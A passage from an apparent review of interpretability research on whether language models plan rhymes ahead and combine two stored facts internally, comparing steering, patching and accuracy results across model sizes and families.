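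A difference between the two tests could explain both results. While the steering stays on, the model can get the new sound directly from the steered activations, whatever the line says, and this could hide any help from the words. The regeneration test prevents this, but the line lacks only its last word, and a phrase like "in a golden" suggests "light" even if the model chose it only two or three words before the end. The steering vector might also carry some of the topics that "-ight" words share, such as darkness and lamps, and the chance level controls for common sounds but not for topics.

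Several findings suggest that the supporting words come late in the line. In Gemma-2-9B, Maar and colleagues traced much of the steering effect to two attention heads, and patching only those heads recovered 59 to 93% of the effect in four couplets. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they usually affect the output only near the end of the second. In a minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features that made a specific upcoming word more likely, such as "night" shortly before "in the night". When they amplified these features in the openings of simple stories, the model sometimes wrote a phrase that led up to the word, such as "had a recurring dream". This became more common with model size, but even at 14 billion parameters only about 10% of the outputs were coherent, contained the word and prepared for it.

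Gemma-2-2B seems to do less than this. Given the prompt that Haiku had completed with "rabbit", it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Nainani and colleagues found no feature at any earlier position that met their planning criteria. Some features responded to sounds and others to compulsion, as in "had to grab", and features for "habit" mattered only immediately before the model wrote the word. Their criteria cover only plans for a specific later token, so a plan for a sound would not count.

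### Where the plan sits

The line break is the position that mattered in Haiku. It is a demanding test because the line-break token has no rhyme, so a model has to move the rhyme information there.

Jacopin ran two main tests for planning in the smallest models. The first used transcoder features to steer the model at the line break before the last line of a four-line poem. In Gemma-2-2B, the injected word became the first word of the last line in 703 of 720 samples, but excluding lines that merely repeated the word, the lines did not rhyme with it. The steering had a strong effect, but only on the next token. In the second test, Jacopin counted all active features and found that those pointing to the coming rhyme were no more common at line breaks than in the middle of lines.

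The other test, by Jacopin, did not use transcoders. He took pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme for the fourth. He replaced the activations in every layer at the line break after that word with those from the other poem, then let the model write the fourth line. The model used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be chance. The test could have detected a switch to the other rhyme in about 1.4% of lines. The activations at the two line breaks did differ, so they reflected the preceding word, but the model did not use that difference to choose the rhyme.

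Jacopin describes the plan as "not recovered" rather than refuted. He ran the patching test only on Gemma-2-2B, because Llama-3.2-1B rhymed too rarely on these prompts. His feature searches started from features that directly promote rhyming words, so they could have missed a more abstract plan. He considers three explanations: planning needs a larger model, the plan exists in a form the transcoders do not capture, or these models improvise. The patching result is evidence against the second but does not decide between the other two. The test also patched only the line break, whereas studies by Maar and colleagues and by Ma and Rui found that smaller models rely on the last word of the first line.

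Maar and colleagues could steer the rhyme in all 23 models at the last word, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B, in both the base and instruction-tuned versions. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma-2-9B, and Gemma-3-27B was the only one of their 14 models that used the line break. In its early layers, patching the last word redirected the rhyme and patching the line break did not. Around layer 30 this reversed. The effect at the line break peaked at layer 33, where the new rhyme appeared in 63% of samples (95% confidence interval 48 to 78%). Steering vectors gave similar results, with rates of 85 to 95% at the line break between layers 30 and 40.

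Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. At the line break, three of these heads put at least 95% of their attention on the last word. Patching one head at a time or the top three together had no measurable effect, but patching all five raised the rate to 46%. A stricter version of the test, which isolated the path from the last word through these heads to the line break, gave 57%, about nine-tenths of the effect of replacing the whole activation at the best layer. Patching random sets of heads had no effect.

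This result shows a planning site but not backward planning, because the prompts already contained the opening words of the second line and the researchers counted only whether the line's ending changed. The evidence for backward planning in the same model comes from the regeneration test. Gemma-3-27B also keeps the rhyme in places other than the line break. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to only the line break or only the last word, the model still planned well, but it failed when they blocked both.

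Size alone cannot explain why a model forms this site. Llama-3.1-70B has more than two and a half times as many parameters as Gemma-3-27B, but patching Llama's line break redirected the rhyme in only 2% of samples. In Qwen-3-32B the figure was 1%. Gemma-2-9B can use the line break, while the larger Gemma-3-12B apparently does not, with 0 in 100 samples. Tokenization is not a sufficient explanation either. Gemma's tokenizer makes the line break a separate token, whereas Qwen-3 and Llama-3 merge it with the comma before it, but the smaller Gemma-3 models also use the separate token and have no such site. Ma and Rui leave open whether Gemma's architecture or its training makes the difference.

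Within the Gemma-3 series alone, the change from 0% at 12 billion parameters to 67% at 27 billion looks abrupt, but the series has no model between those sizes, so the change could be gradual.

### Why planning may come late

Hanna and Ameisen conjecture that models learn to plan late because backward planning takes many separate skills. A model has to learn to represent a later word and then learn, separately for each kind of context, how that word should shape what comes before it. Knowing that "an" goes before "accountant" does not help a model build a comparison that can end in "rabbit". Each of these skills reduces loss only a little, so models first learn simpler ways to predict text. This applies the priority explanation for size thresholds to planning.

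The different circuits support the idea that models learn planning piece by piece. In Gemma-2-9B, the two heads that carry the rhyme contribute little when the model answers questions, and a different head is important there. The planning that Nainani and colleagues found in Gemma-2-2B also fits this idea, because code is common in that model's training text. They compared the model's base and instruction-tuned versions on problems that the instruction-tuned version solved. The base version handled the improvised cases consistently but did worse on the planned ones, which suggests that more training strengthened planning without a change in model size.

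Llama-3.1-70B is harder for the conjecture to explain, because it should have room for a plan at the line break if capacity is the only limit. The conjecture can still hold if looking back at the last word works well enough that using another site would barely reduce the loss. But then it doesn't predict the size at which a given kind of planning should appear. A more direct test, which none of these studies ran, would be to train small models on text that rewards planning and see whether the threshold moves.

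### Universal from one billion parameters, and emerging with scale

Maar and colleagues call implicit planning a universal mechanism, present in models from 1 billion parameters up. Hanna and Ameisen say that it emerges with scale, and Ma and Rui say that a causally active planning site emerges only in certain sizes and architectures. The ladder shows to what extent these claims are about different things.

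| Rung | Found in | Absent or unclear in |
|---|---|---|
| Readable at the line break | Gemma-3 from 1 billion; Qwen-3-32B; Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen-3 and Llama-3 up to 8 billion |
| Steerable at the last word | All 23 steered models, from 1 billion | Qwen-3-0.6B |
| Changed path | All 23 steered models; Qwen-3 with 8 and 14 billion | Qwen-3 with 0.6 and 1.7 billion |
| Supporting path | All 23 steered models, by regeneration | Qwen-3 up to 14 billion, when steering stays on |
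| Same site | Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B | Gemma-2-2B; Gemma-3 up to 12 billion; Qwen-3 up to 32 billion; Llama-3 up to 70 billion |

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies use different criteria for planning. Maar and colleagues tested whether an effect exceeds chance, and it did in their smallest models. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether models succeed consistently, and only much larger models did. Both findings are consistent with planning that strengthens steadily with size, and Maar and colleagues report that planning is weaker in small models. They also count a plan for a family of rhymes, while Nainani and colleagues require a plan for a specific word. The choice of models adds to the difference, because small Qwen-3 models rhyme less readily than small models from the other two model families.

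Two disagreements remain after the definitions are matched. The clearer one is about the supporting path in Qwen-3. Both groups tested whether a steered line favours its new rhyme, and they got different results. Running both tests on the same lines would show whether Hanna and Ameisen's method hides the support or the regeneration test finds it too easily.

The strength of the effects is also in dispute. Jacopin objects that Maar and colleagues multiply every steering vector by 1.5 although the vectors' lengths vary greatly, from 4 in Llama-3.2-1B to 116 in Gemma-2-2B. The same multiplier may therefore steer one model much more strongly than another. When he repeated the method on three models, it lowered the rhyming rate of Llama-3.2-3B from 60% to 30% but raised that of Gemma-2-2B. His experiment differed somewhat from theirs, however, because he steered at a fixed depth of 80% of the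 layers, while Maar and colleagues describe choosing the best layer and position for each model.

The objection matters more for comparing model sizes than for whether a given model can be steered. Patching has no multiplier to set, and Ma and Rui's rates at the last word also rise with size among the smaller models of each family. The rates then level off at about 90% in Gemma-3-12B and 87% in Llama-3.2-3B, and the larger models in those two families score slightly lower.

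## How a model combines two facts without writing out the steps

Latent multi-hop reasoning, the third candidate, combines stored facts inside the network without writing out the steps. "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" is a two-hop question, because it takes two facts to answer: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. The question never names Texas, which is the bridge entity that links the facts. In symbols,

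$$\text{bridge} = r_1(\text{source}), \qquad \text{answer} = r_2(\text{bridge})$$

where the source is Dallas, $r_1$ is "the state containing" and $r_2$ is "the capital of". A model that writes out a chain of thought prints "Texas" and then reads it back like any other word. To answer at once, it has to form a representation of Texas in one layer and use it in a later one.

### From Dallas to Austin

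Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the Dallas sentence with "Austin" at a probability of 98%. Lindsey and colleagues traced the circuit with the same transcoder they used for the rabbit couplet. Features for Dallas activate a group of features for Texas, which respond to many Texas-related contexts and not to Dallas or Austin in particular. The word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals in general. Together, the Texas features and the capital features raise the score of "Austin". The circuit also contains a connection from Dallas to the features that promote "Austin" that bypasses the Texas features.

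The researchers tested the circuit by intervening in the model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became inactive and the model answered "Albany" (34%) or "Sacramento" (33%), which are capitals of other states. They then suppressed the Texas features and injected features for other places, taken from similar prompts about Oakland, Savannah, Vancouver, Shanghai and Thessaloniki.

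| Injected in place of Texas | Model's answer | Probability | Strength of injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Sacramento | 97% | 2× |
| Georgia | Atlanta | 78% | 2× |
| British Columbia | Victoria | 92% | 8× |
| China | Beijing | 66% | 8× |
| Byzantine Empire | Constantinople | 93% | 8× |

The swaps are the best evidence here. The prompt still contained "Dallas", and a memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain how California features produced "Sacramento". The step from a place to its capital must therefore take the place as an input, whichever prompt supplied it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that places outside the United States needed stronger injections because their features fit less naturally into a circuit about states. The experiment doesn't show how much of the 98% comes from the route through Texas and how much from the direct connection.

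Researchers have the tools to look for the same circuit in a small open model. *Circuit-Diff*, for example, a 2026 paper on where a model stores facts, builds on the open-source program circuit-tracer (Hanna and colleagues, 2025) and a transcoder with 426,000 features for Gemma-2-2B. Finding a Texas step in a model of that size, and confirming it with the same swaps, would be direct evidence of a small-model counterpart. A single traced prompt cannot show how common the step is, so researchers have used simpler methods on thousands of questions to find out.

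### Right answers without composition

A model may answer a two-hop question correctly without composing the two facts. It may have memorised the answer to the whole question from its training text, guessed an answer that is common for that kind of question, or used a co-occurrence shortcut, in which the source and the answer appear together so often that the model links them without the bridge.

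Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, filtered out questions that a model could answer through frequency guesses or co-occurrence. One question was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To catch frequency guesses, they removed the source, "Imagine", and asked for "the spouse of the performer". To catch co-occurrence, they removed the first relation, "the performer of", and asked for "the spouse of Imagine". They dropped the question if the model answered "Yoko Ono" to either. The filters removed 10 to 14% of the 82,020 questions, depending on the model.

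Neither filter catches memorisation, because a model that has memorised the full sentence may fail on both shortened versions and still answer the original. Checking the training text for every such sentence is rarely feasible. This is a serious problem for estimates of how well models compose. Pan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues in which performance fell by nearly a factor of three once the researchers removed questions open to shortcuts. In that study, the bridge could be read from the activations when models reasoned through it, but not when they took a shortcut.

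### Invented facts

Invented facts rule out all three alternatives, since no training text can contain the answer. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) made up 693 pairs of linked facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in a city called Showing." They fine-tuned four models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini) on the single facts, each phrased 30 ways. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, both with and without written steps, so that the models could learn to combine facts. They tested the models on the other 243 pairs.

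All four models recalled the single facts and did well on the two-hop questions when they could write "Hay" first. Without written steps, they were at chance. In the two open models, where the researchers could measure the loss on any answer, the correct city had about the same loss as a city drawn at random from the test set, so the models did not have a weak ability that the accuracy scores missed.

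The outcome changed when one of the facts was real. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B only the invented fact, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and then asked about a real attribute of Scala, such as its creator. They did this with 17 sets of invented facts and 63 kinds of question. The model recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time, but it answered only roughly 20% of the two-hop questions without written steps. It could therefore recall both facts for about 65% of the questions, and it combined them in roughly three out of ten of those cases.

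| Where the two facts came from | Two-hop accuracy without written steps |
|---|---|
| Both invented, learned in separate documents | Chance, in all four models |
| Both invented, learned in the same document | Above zero (Llama 3 8B) |
| Both invented, given in the prompt among ten unrelated chains | Above zero (Llama 3 8B) |
| One invented, one known from pretraining | About 20% (Llama 3 8B) |

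The last result is the clearest evidence of composition, and it comes from a model with 8 billion parameters. The same-document result is weaker evidence because "Russ" and "Showing" appear together there, so the model can link them directly. GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts, but Balesni and colleagues warn that facts learned in fine-tuning may behave differently from those learned in pretraining. They also consider it unclear how the ability to combine facts changes with model size.

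### A bridge that arrives too late

Models often fail at two-hop questions even when they answer a separate question about each fact correctly. The order of the layers may be the reason. If the answer to the first hop appears in layer 20 and the model stores the second fact in layer 10, the second lookup cannot happen.

Biran and colleagues used a method called Patchscopes to measure the layer at which the bridge appears. They copied the activation at the last word of the source, here "Imagine", into another prompt, a list of names with short descriptions that ends in a placeholder. If the model then described John Lennon, they counted the bridge as readable at that layer. They did the same for the answer, using the activation at the last word of the question. The table gives the average layer at which the bridge and the answer became readable, both for questions the model answered correctly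 and for those it failed despite having learned both facts.

| Model | Layers | Bridge, correct answers | Bridge, failed answers | Answer, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

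In every model, the bridge appeared before the answer, as two-step composition requires. Biran and colleagues also conclude that the bridge generally appears later when the model fails. This holds in four of the six models, and in one of those four the difference is only 0.2 layers. The averages cover only the questions where the bridge was readable, 41 to 78% of them. Patchscopes shares the main limitation of probes.

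Their intervention, back-patching, is better evidence for lateness. They took an activation from a later layer, put it into an earlier layer at the same position of the same prompt, and ran the model from there. This gives the bridge another pass through layers it had missed. For up to 66% of the failed questions, some choice of layers produced the correct answer. That figure is an upper limit on what lateness could explain, because the researchers searched for the best pair of layers for each question, and a 32-layer model has about 500 pairs. Even so, the models had the knowledge they needed, but in layers that had already run by the time the bridge was available.

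### What later work corrects

*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to longer chains. For two-hop questions it found the usual order. In Llama 3 8B, the first bridge became readable at the source around layer 4.6 and the answer at the end of the question around layer 10.1. For four-hop questions the order reversed, with the answer readable around layer 4.2 and the first bridge around layer 5.6, so the model cannot have computed the answer strictly hop by hop.

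Their explanation is that the early layers already recall likely answers from the wording of the question, and later attention heads select among them. To test whether this early recall matters, they replaced single activations with versions from a run in which they had added noise to the source. In GPT-J-6B, an older open model with 6 billion parameters, replacing early-layer activations at the last words of the question lowered the probability of the correct answer more than replacing them at the source. In Llama 3 8B, the stronger model, replacing them at the source had a much larger effect. The weaker model therefore seems to depend more on something close to an informed guess. Liu and colleagues kept only questions for which the model also knew every single fact, but a model can still use shortcuts on those questions, so some of the reversed cases may be shortcuts rather than a different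 form of composition.

Models also fail for reasons other than lateness. Llama 3 8B failed 420 of the 1,029 two-hop questions for which it knew both facts. Across their chains, Liu and colleagues found two weaknesses in the failed cases. The later facts were less readable in the early layers, and at the end of the question the answer was often no more prominent than the bridge. Pan and colleagues describe a similar finding by Yu and colleagues, that errors occur when the signal for the bridge is stronger than the signal for the answer.

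Balesni and colleagues tested the lateness explanation on invented facts. If models stored facts at random depths, the two facts would be in the right order about half the time, so accuracy should be near 50% rather than at chance. They then forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by letting the first facts change only layers up to 12 and the second facts only layers 12 to 24. Accuracy stayed at chance. It also stayed at chance when they added a training signal that rewarded the model for representing the bridge in layer 10. The model learned to represent the bridges in its training data this way, but not new ones.

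One possible explanation is a mismatch between two roles of the bridge, the entity that connects the two facts. The model learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns that Russ is married to Hay, but it learns to read "Hay" as an input word when it learns where Hay was born. A two-hop question requires the output of the first lookup to serve as the input of the second, and nothing in the training makes those two representations alike. This explanation was speculative when first proposed, but researchers have since tested something very close to it in small networks.

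### Composing circuits in small networks

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained transformers from scratch on artificial facts. The networks learned to compose only through grokking, in which a network becomes accurate on new examples long after it has fitted the training examples. The circuit has the same layout that Biran and colleagues found in the large language models, with lower layers finding the bridge and upper layers using it to look up the answer. Later studies that follow this setup use a network with 8 layers of width 768. By the rule of thumb for parameter counts, it has about 57 million parameters, less than a hundredth of Llama 3 8B.

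The networks did not combine facts that they had seen only individually. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, traced this failure to the second fact. They trained a network on every fact individually, but on two-hop examples built from only some of the facts. The network could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in two-hop examples during training, even if the first had not. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, the network stayed near chance however long it trained.

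The researchers traced the successes to layer 5, where the network represents the bridge entity, the one that links the two facts. In a two-hop question, they replaced this representation with one of the same entity taken from a different fact, such as "Texas" reached from Houston instead of Dallas. Early in training, the swap made the network answer incorrectly. Later, the network could still answer correctly after the swap, and it did so more often as its accuracy on new questions rose. It had come to represent an entity the same way whichever fact led to it.

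The failures came from the upper layers. When the network answers a single-fact question, the answer is already present by layer 5, and a simple linear function approximates everything the later layers do. Those layers learn to pass on an answer instead of looking one up from a bridge. When Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers further on the neglected facts, presented as activations rather than words, accuracy on the failed questions rose substantially. They also built a network whose top four layers share their parameters with the bottom four, so that the layers that store facts run twice. It generalised to every kind of test question with only half as many distinct layer parameters, so the original cannot have failed for lack of capacity.

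The same rule fits the invented-facts experiment, though this is an inference across very different models. When the models failed, the test questions relied on second facts that they had never used as a second step. When they succeeded, the second fact was real, such as who created Scala, and they had probably used it in many contexts during pretraining.

### Training data against size

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, trained an 8-layer network on facts about 200 entities and kept 5% of the facts out of all two-hop examples. With ordinary training, accuracy on two-hop questions about those facts stayed near zero. They then changed only the training data, adding a second copy of each single fact, padded with a placeholder token so that it occupied the position of the second step in a two-hop question. The network eventually answered all the held-out questions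 correctly.

Further runs showed which parts of the change were necessary. The network failed on the held-out facts when they were the only ones in the padded format, so the format has to be shared with facts that the network already uses in composition. When only some of the held-out facts were padded, the network passed only part of the test. Without two-hop examples, it did not learn to compose facts at all. The network learned a circuit from the two-hop examples, and the shared format connected that circuit to other facts.

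According to Pan and colleagues, Wang's group found that grokking happens faster when the training data has a higher ratio of two-hop examples to single facts. Abramov and colleagues found that this ratio is often too low in natural text to trigger grokking, but adding artificial two-hop examples can raise it enough. A small language model could therefore lack the circuit because ordinary text seldom requires it, even though a network with 57 million parameters has room for it. The amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of hops, although starting with short chains reduces this considerably.

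Pan and colleagues describe composition as arriving suddenly, but it may develop less abruptly during training than induction heads do. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, accuracy on new questions rose steadily to its maximum, and the bridge representations gradually became consistent. A late rise in accuracy also does not show that a model has learned the composing circuit. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that transformers with shared parameters can grok without using the circuit and can acquire it without grokking.

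The small networks are only partly comparable to language models because they process a few symbols per question and train on far more two-hop examples than ordinary text provides. Venuto and Venuto used 12.6 two-hop examples for each single fact. Experiments with the small networks show that a small transformer can contain a circuit that combines two facts, much as work on the chess network showed that a small transformer can look ahead.

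## How two-step recall changes with model size and generation

Training data can determine whether a small network learns to combine two facts. In the language models people use, however, a new generation usually has more parameters, different training data and more post-training than the last. Developers of closed models seldom publish these details. If a new model answers more two-hop questions than its predecessor, the score does not show which change was responsible.

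In 2023, Ofir Press and colleagues introduced an early measure of two-step recall, the compositionality gap. It is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong even though it correctly answers a separate question about each fact. They found that larger models improved faster on single facts than on two-hop questions, so the gap did not shrink, even at 175 billion parameters.

### The two hops measured separately in LLaMA-2

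Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) asked in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* which of the two hops improves with size. They compared LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 45,595 prompts covering 52 combinations of relations. One prompt was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder.

To test the first hop, they took the activation $x^\ell$ at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" in layer $\ell$ and converted it directly into token scores, as if layer $\ell$ were the last layer. The recall of the bridge is the log probability that this gives to the first token of the name:

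$$\text{recall}_\ell = \log \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{norm}(x^\ell)\big)_{\text{Stevie}}$$

Here $W$ is the model's own final conversion from vectors to token scores, and $\mathrm{norm}$ is the rescaling before it. The researchers then changed either the song ("the singer of 'Thriller'") or the relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'") so that the description no longer referred to Wonder. If the model works out who the singer is, recall should be higher with the original description. Without such a tendency, recall would be higher with the original about half the time.

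For the second hop, they nudged the activation in the direction that raises recall fastest,

$$\hat{x}^\ell = x^\ell + \alpha\,\nabla_{x^\ell}\,\text{recall}_\ell$$

and checked whether this brought the model's prediction closer to the one it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They compared the two sets of token probabilities and ignored whether the answer was right, so the test also works when a model has the wrong name for Wonder's mother. A model with random parameters passed about half the time.

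| Share of prompts that pass, at the best layer | Chance | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, different song | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| First hop, different relation | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Second hop | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The first hop became stronger with model size, mostly between 13 and 70 billion parameters, but the second did not. When the researchers changed the relation, the share of prompts that passed both tests rose only from 0.38 in the smallest model to 0.43 in the largest, compared with 0.25 by chance. When they changed the song, the share was already 0.46 in the smallest model and was no higher in the larger ones.

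The small rise may come entirely from the first hop. If the two hops were independent, the share passing both would be the product of the separate shares, or 0.40 for the smallest model and 0.46 for the largest. Both values are close to what Yang and colleagues measured, although the separate shares peak at different layers. The pattern also fits earlier findings, summarised by Zhang and colleagues, that models often retrieved the bridge but did not use it in their higher layers.

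The averages combine kinds of question with very different results. Prompts about the president of the country with a given national anthem passed the second-hop test 84%, 89% and 82% of the time at the three sizes, so the 7-billion-parameter model did as well on them as the largest one. The number of combinations, out of 52, that passed the second-hop test more than 80% of the time fell from 10 to 7 to 5 as model size increased.

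These tests measure which way a small nudge moves the prediction, not whether the model answers correctly. They also follow only one layer at a time. Yang and colleagues note that a model may combine facts along other routes, so their figures may be a lower bound.

### Accuracy once shortcuts are removed

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024), by an overlapping group of researchers, was the most careful accuracy test of that period. It starts from the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge is 1984 and the answer is the United States, but so many texts mention Johansson and the United States together that a model could answer without working out the year.

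They therefore kept a question only if its source and its answer never appeared together, under any of their names, in about 4.8 billion documents. They also removed sources whose names give away the bridge, such as the University of Washington. During testing they discarded questions that a model could answer from a shortened version, as Biran and colleagues had done. They also discarded answers in which the model wrote the bridge first. This left 7,232 questions. They found that for 85% of the questions Press and colleagues had used, the source and the answer appeared together in at least one document of a single public collection. The older evidence on the compositionality gap therefore mixes composition with memorised associations.

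The score is the share of two-hop questions that a model answers correctly, counting only those for which it knows both facts. Of the 41 models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 8.4%, followed by GPT-4o, at 7.6%. These scores are low, but they depend heavily on the type of bridge.

| Bridge | Questions in the set | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
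| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All, including city and university | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

More than 96% of the questions have a year as the bridge, because the filter removed far more of the other questions. A typical question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a certain person was born. The overall score therefore mostly reflects performance on year questions. The country result is striking but is based on at most 166 questions, most of which ask for a country's national anthem.

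Yang and colleagues suggest that country questions are easier because models often learn facts about a country together, or already combined, during pretraining. They supported part of this explanation with Patchscopes, the method that reads a bridge out of an activation. In a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the bridge was readable more often when it was a country than when it was a year. If the explanation is right, the difference between the two kinds of question comes from the training text, since the same model answered both.

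To isolate the effect of size, the comparison between larger and smaller models of the same family included only questions for which both models knew both facts. GPT-4o answered 118 more questions correctly than GPT-4o mini, a gap of 6.7 percentage points. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 31 more than Gemini 1.5 Flash, a gap of 2.4 points. Open models from Mistral (12 to 123 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (32 and 72 billion) also improved with size.

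Yang and colleagues call these gains marginal. They are small next to the gains that larger models made when they could write out the steps, which took GPT-4o to 92.8%, but they may not be small in relative terms. If GPT-4o scored close to its overall 7.6% on the shared questions, GPT-4o mini answered only about 1% of them correctly, and the larger model did several times better. Neither the gap in percentage points nor the ratio is enough to call the change slow or abrupt.

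Tests of OLMo 7B also show the order of learning within a training run. Its training data is public, so the researchers could verify that the source and the answer had never appeared in the same training sequence. They examined 557 checkpoints, spaced 1,000 updates apart. On 110 questions, the model knew both facts at some point and was unlikely to be guessing, and it answered 13 of these correctly at some checkpoint. In 12 of the 13, it learned the single facts before it answered the two-hop question. Testing so many checkpoints gives the model many chances to be right by luck, so the number of real successes could be smaller. Still, the result suggests that a model with 7 billion parameters can occasionally combine facts that no training text put together.

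### Stored facts in models that differ only in size

Commercial model families don't allow a clean test of the effect of size because their training data is unknown. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) ran a clean test by training GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 fictional people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthday and a university, plus one friend and one enemy. A two-hop question asks, for example, for the birthday of someone's friend.

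| Parameters | Single facts | Two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 93% | 1% |
| 354 million | 94% | 1% |
| 774 million | 94% | 1% |

These results are for people who appeared only in single-fact biographies. In other runs with the smallest model, Karmim and colleagues added text that stated two-hop facts about some of the people without naming the bridge, like "the birthday of this person's friend is...". After fine-tuning on part of that group, the model correctly answered up to 76% of two-hop questions about the rest. Adding only text that always named the bridge left accuracy at 2%. For people outside the group, two-hop accuracy stayed at 1 to 2% with all nine training mixtures they tried.

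Karmim and colleagues conclude that exposure during pretraining is necessary and that capacity is not the limit. The first conclusion may be too broad. Venuto and Venuto found that training on padded copies of single facts was enough for a model to compose held-out facts. Karmim and colleagues did not try this format. A fact may need to be trained in the right position, rather than appear in a two-hop text.

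The second part is also only partly tested. All three sizes failed on people for whom the training signal was missing, which shows that a sixfold increase in parameters does not replace the signal. The size comparison did not include the people in the two-hop texts, so it does not show how models of different sizes use the signal when it is present. The 76% may not reflect composition either, because the pretraining text had already stated two-hop facts about these people. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models learned associations for particular people rather than a general way to combine facts.

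### Two steps with every fact in the prompt

A related test in *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) requires no stored knowledge. The prompt gives the birth years of three people and says that each of three others was born in the same year as one of the first three. The model has to give the birth year of someone in the second group. For example, if the prompt says that Ann was born in 1962 and Dan was born in the same year as Ann, the correct answer for Dan is 1962.

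This still takes two steps in order, since the model must find Ann before it can look up her year. But it requires no recall, because the whole chain is in the text. Finding Ann in a late layer is also less of a problem, because attention heads in the layers after it can still read the second fact from the prompt. A model could therefore pass this test and fail when it must recall the facts, or the reverse.

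Allen-Zhu trained models with 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters from scratch on a trillion tokens of filtered web text. All of them could repeat a single stated birth year almost perfectly when the prompt contained no other text. On the two-hop question, guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, while every other model stayed within five percentage points of guessing. Most of the larger transformers' advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text separated the statements. Other wordings, and other attributes such as cities, gave similar results.

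This is a better test of size than most comparisons because all the models were trained on the same number of tokens. The rise from guessing to 50% between 3 and 8 billion parameters could be the start of a gradual improvement or an abrupt jump, and three sizes are too few to tell which. The largest model also had 32 layers, compared with 26 in the 3-billion model, and used a different tokenizer.

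Smaller transformers may still be able to learn the task. In earlier experiments that Allen-Zhu describes, a transformer with fewer than 100 million parameters quickly became almost perfect at a similar multi-hop task when its examples appeared throughout pretraining. Balesni and colleagues also found that Llama 3 8B could combine invented facts listed in its prompt, so the weak score at 8 billion parameters may not hold for other models of that size. Allen-Zhu advises developers to put simple two-hop examples into the pretraining text early instead of saving them for later training.

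### Longer chains without written steps

Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, measured how many steps a model can carry out before it answers. Four letters start in four boxes, the prompt lists swaps between boxes, and the model must give the final arrangement. There are 24 possible arrangements, so a random guess is right 4.2% of the time. Like Allen-Zhu's birth years, the task involves no stored facts, but each swap acts on the result of the previous one.

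The main series is Qwen-3, the family in which Hanna and Ameisen traced planning. All five sizes were trained on the same amount of text, 36 trillion tokens. The table gives accuracy when the model had to answer immediately. Post-trained models were trained further after pretraining.

| Task | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two swaps, base model | 2% | 31% | 37% | 34% | 51% |
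| Two swaps, post-trained | 9% | 23% | 46% | 45% | 58% |
| Four or more swaps, post-trained | 4% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 4% |

Accuracy on two swaps rises across the series, with a flat stretch between 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each figure is based on 300 problems, which gives a margin of about six percentage points either way when accuracy is near 50%, so small dips could be chance. Xin fitted a smooth curve to the ten models and put its halfway point at 9.6 billion parameters, close to the size of the largest model, so the ability was still growing in the largest models tested.

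With four or more swaps, models of every size scored at chance. The 14-billion-parameter model solved 58% of two-swap problems, so if it handled four swaps as two successive pairs, it would get about a third right. It got 4%, which is too low to come from errors accumulating gradually and suggests a limit on the number of dependent steps it can take internally. Xin did not test three swaps or models above 14 billion parameters, so it is unknown where the limit lies or whether larger models pass it suddenly.

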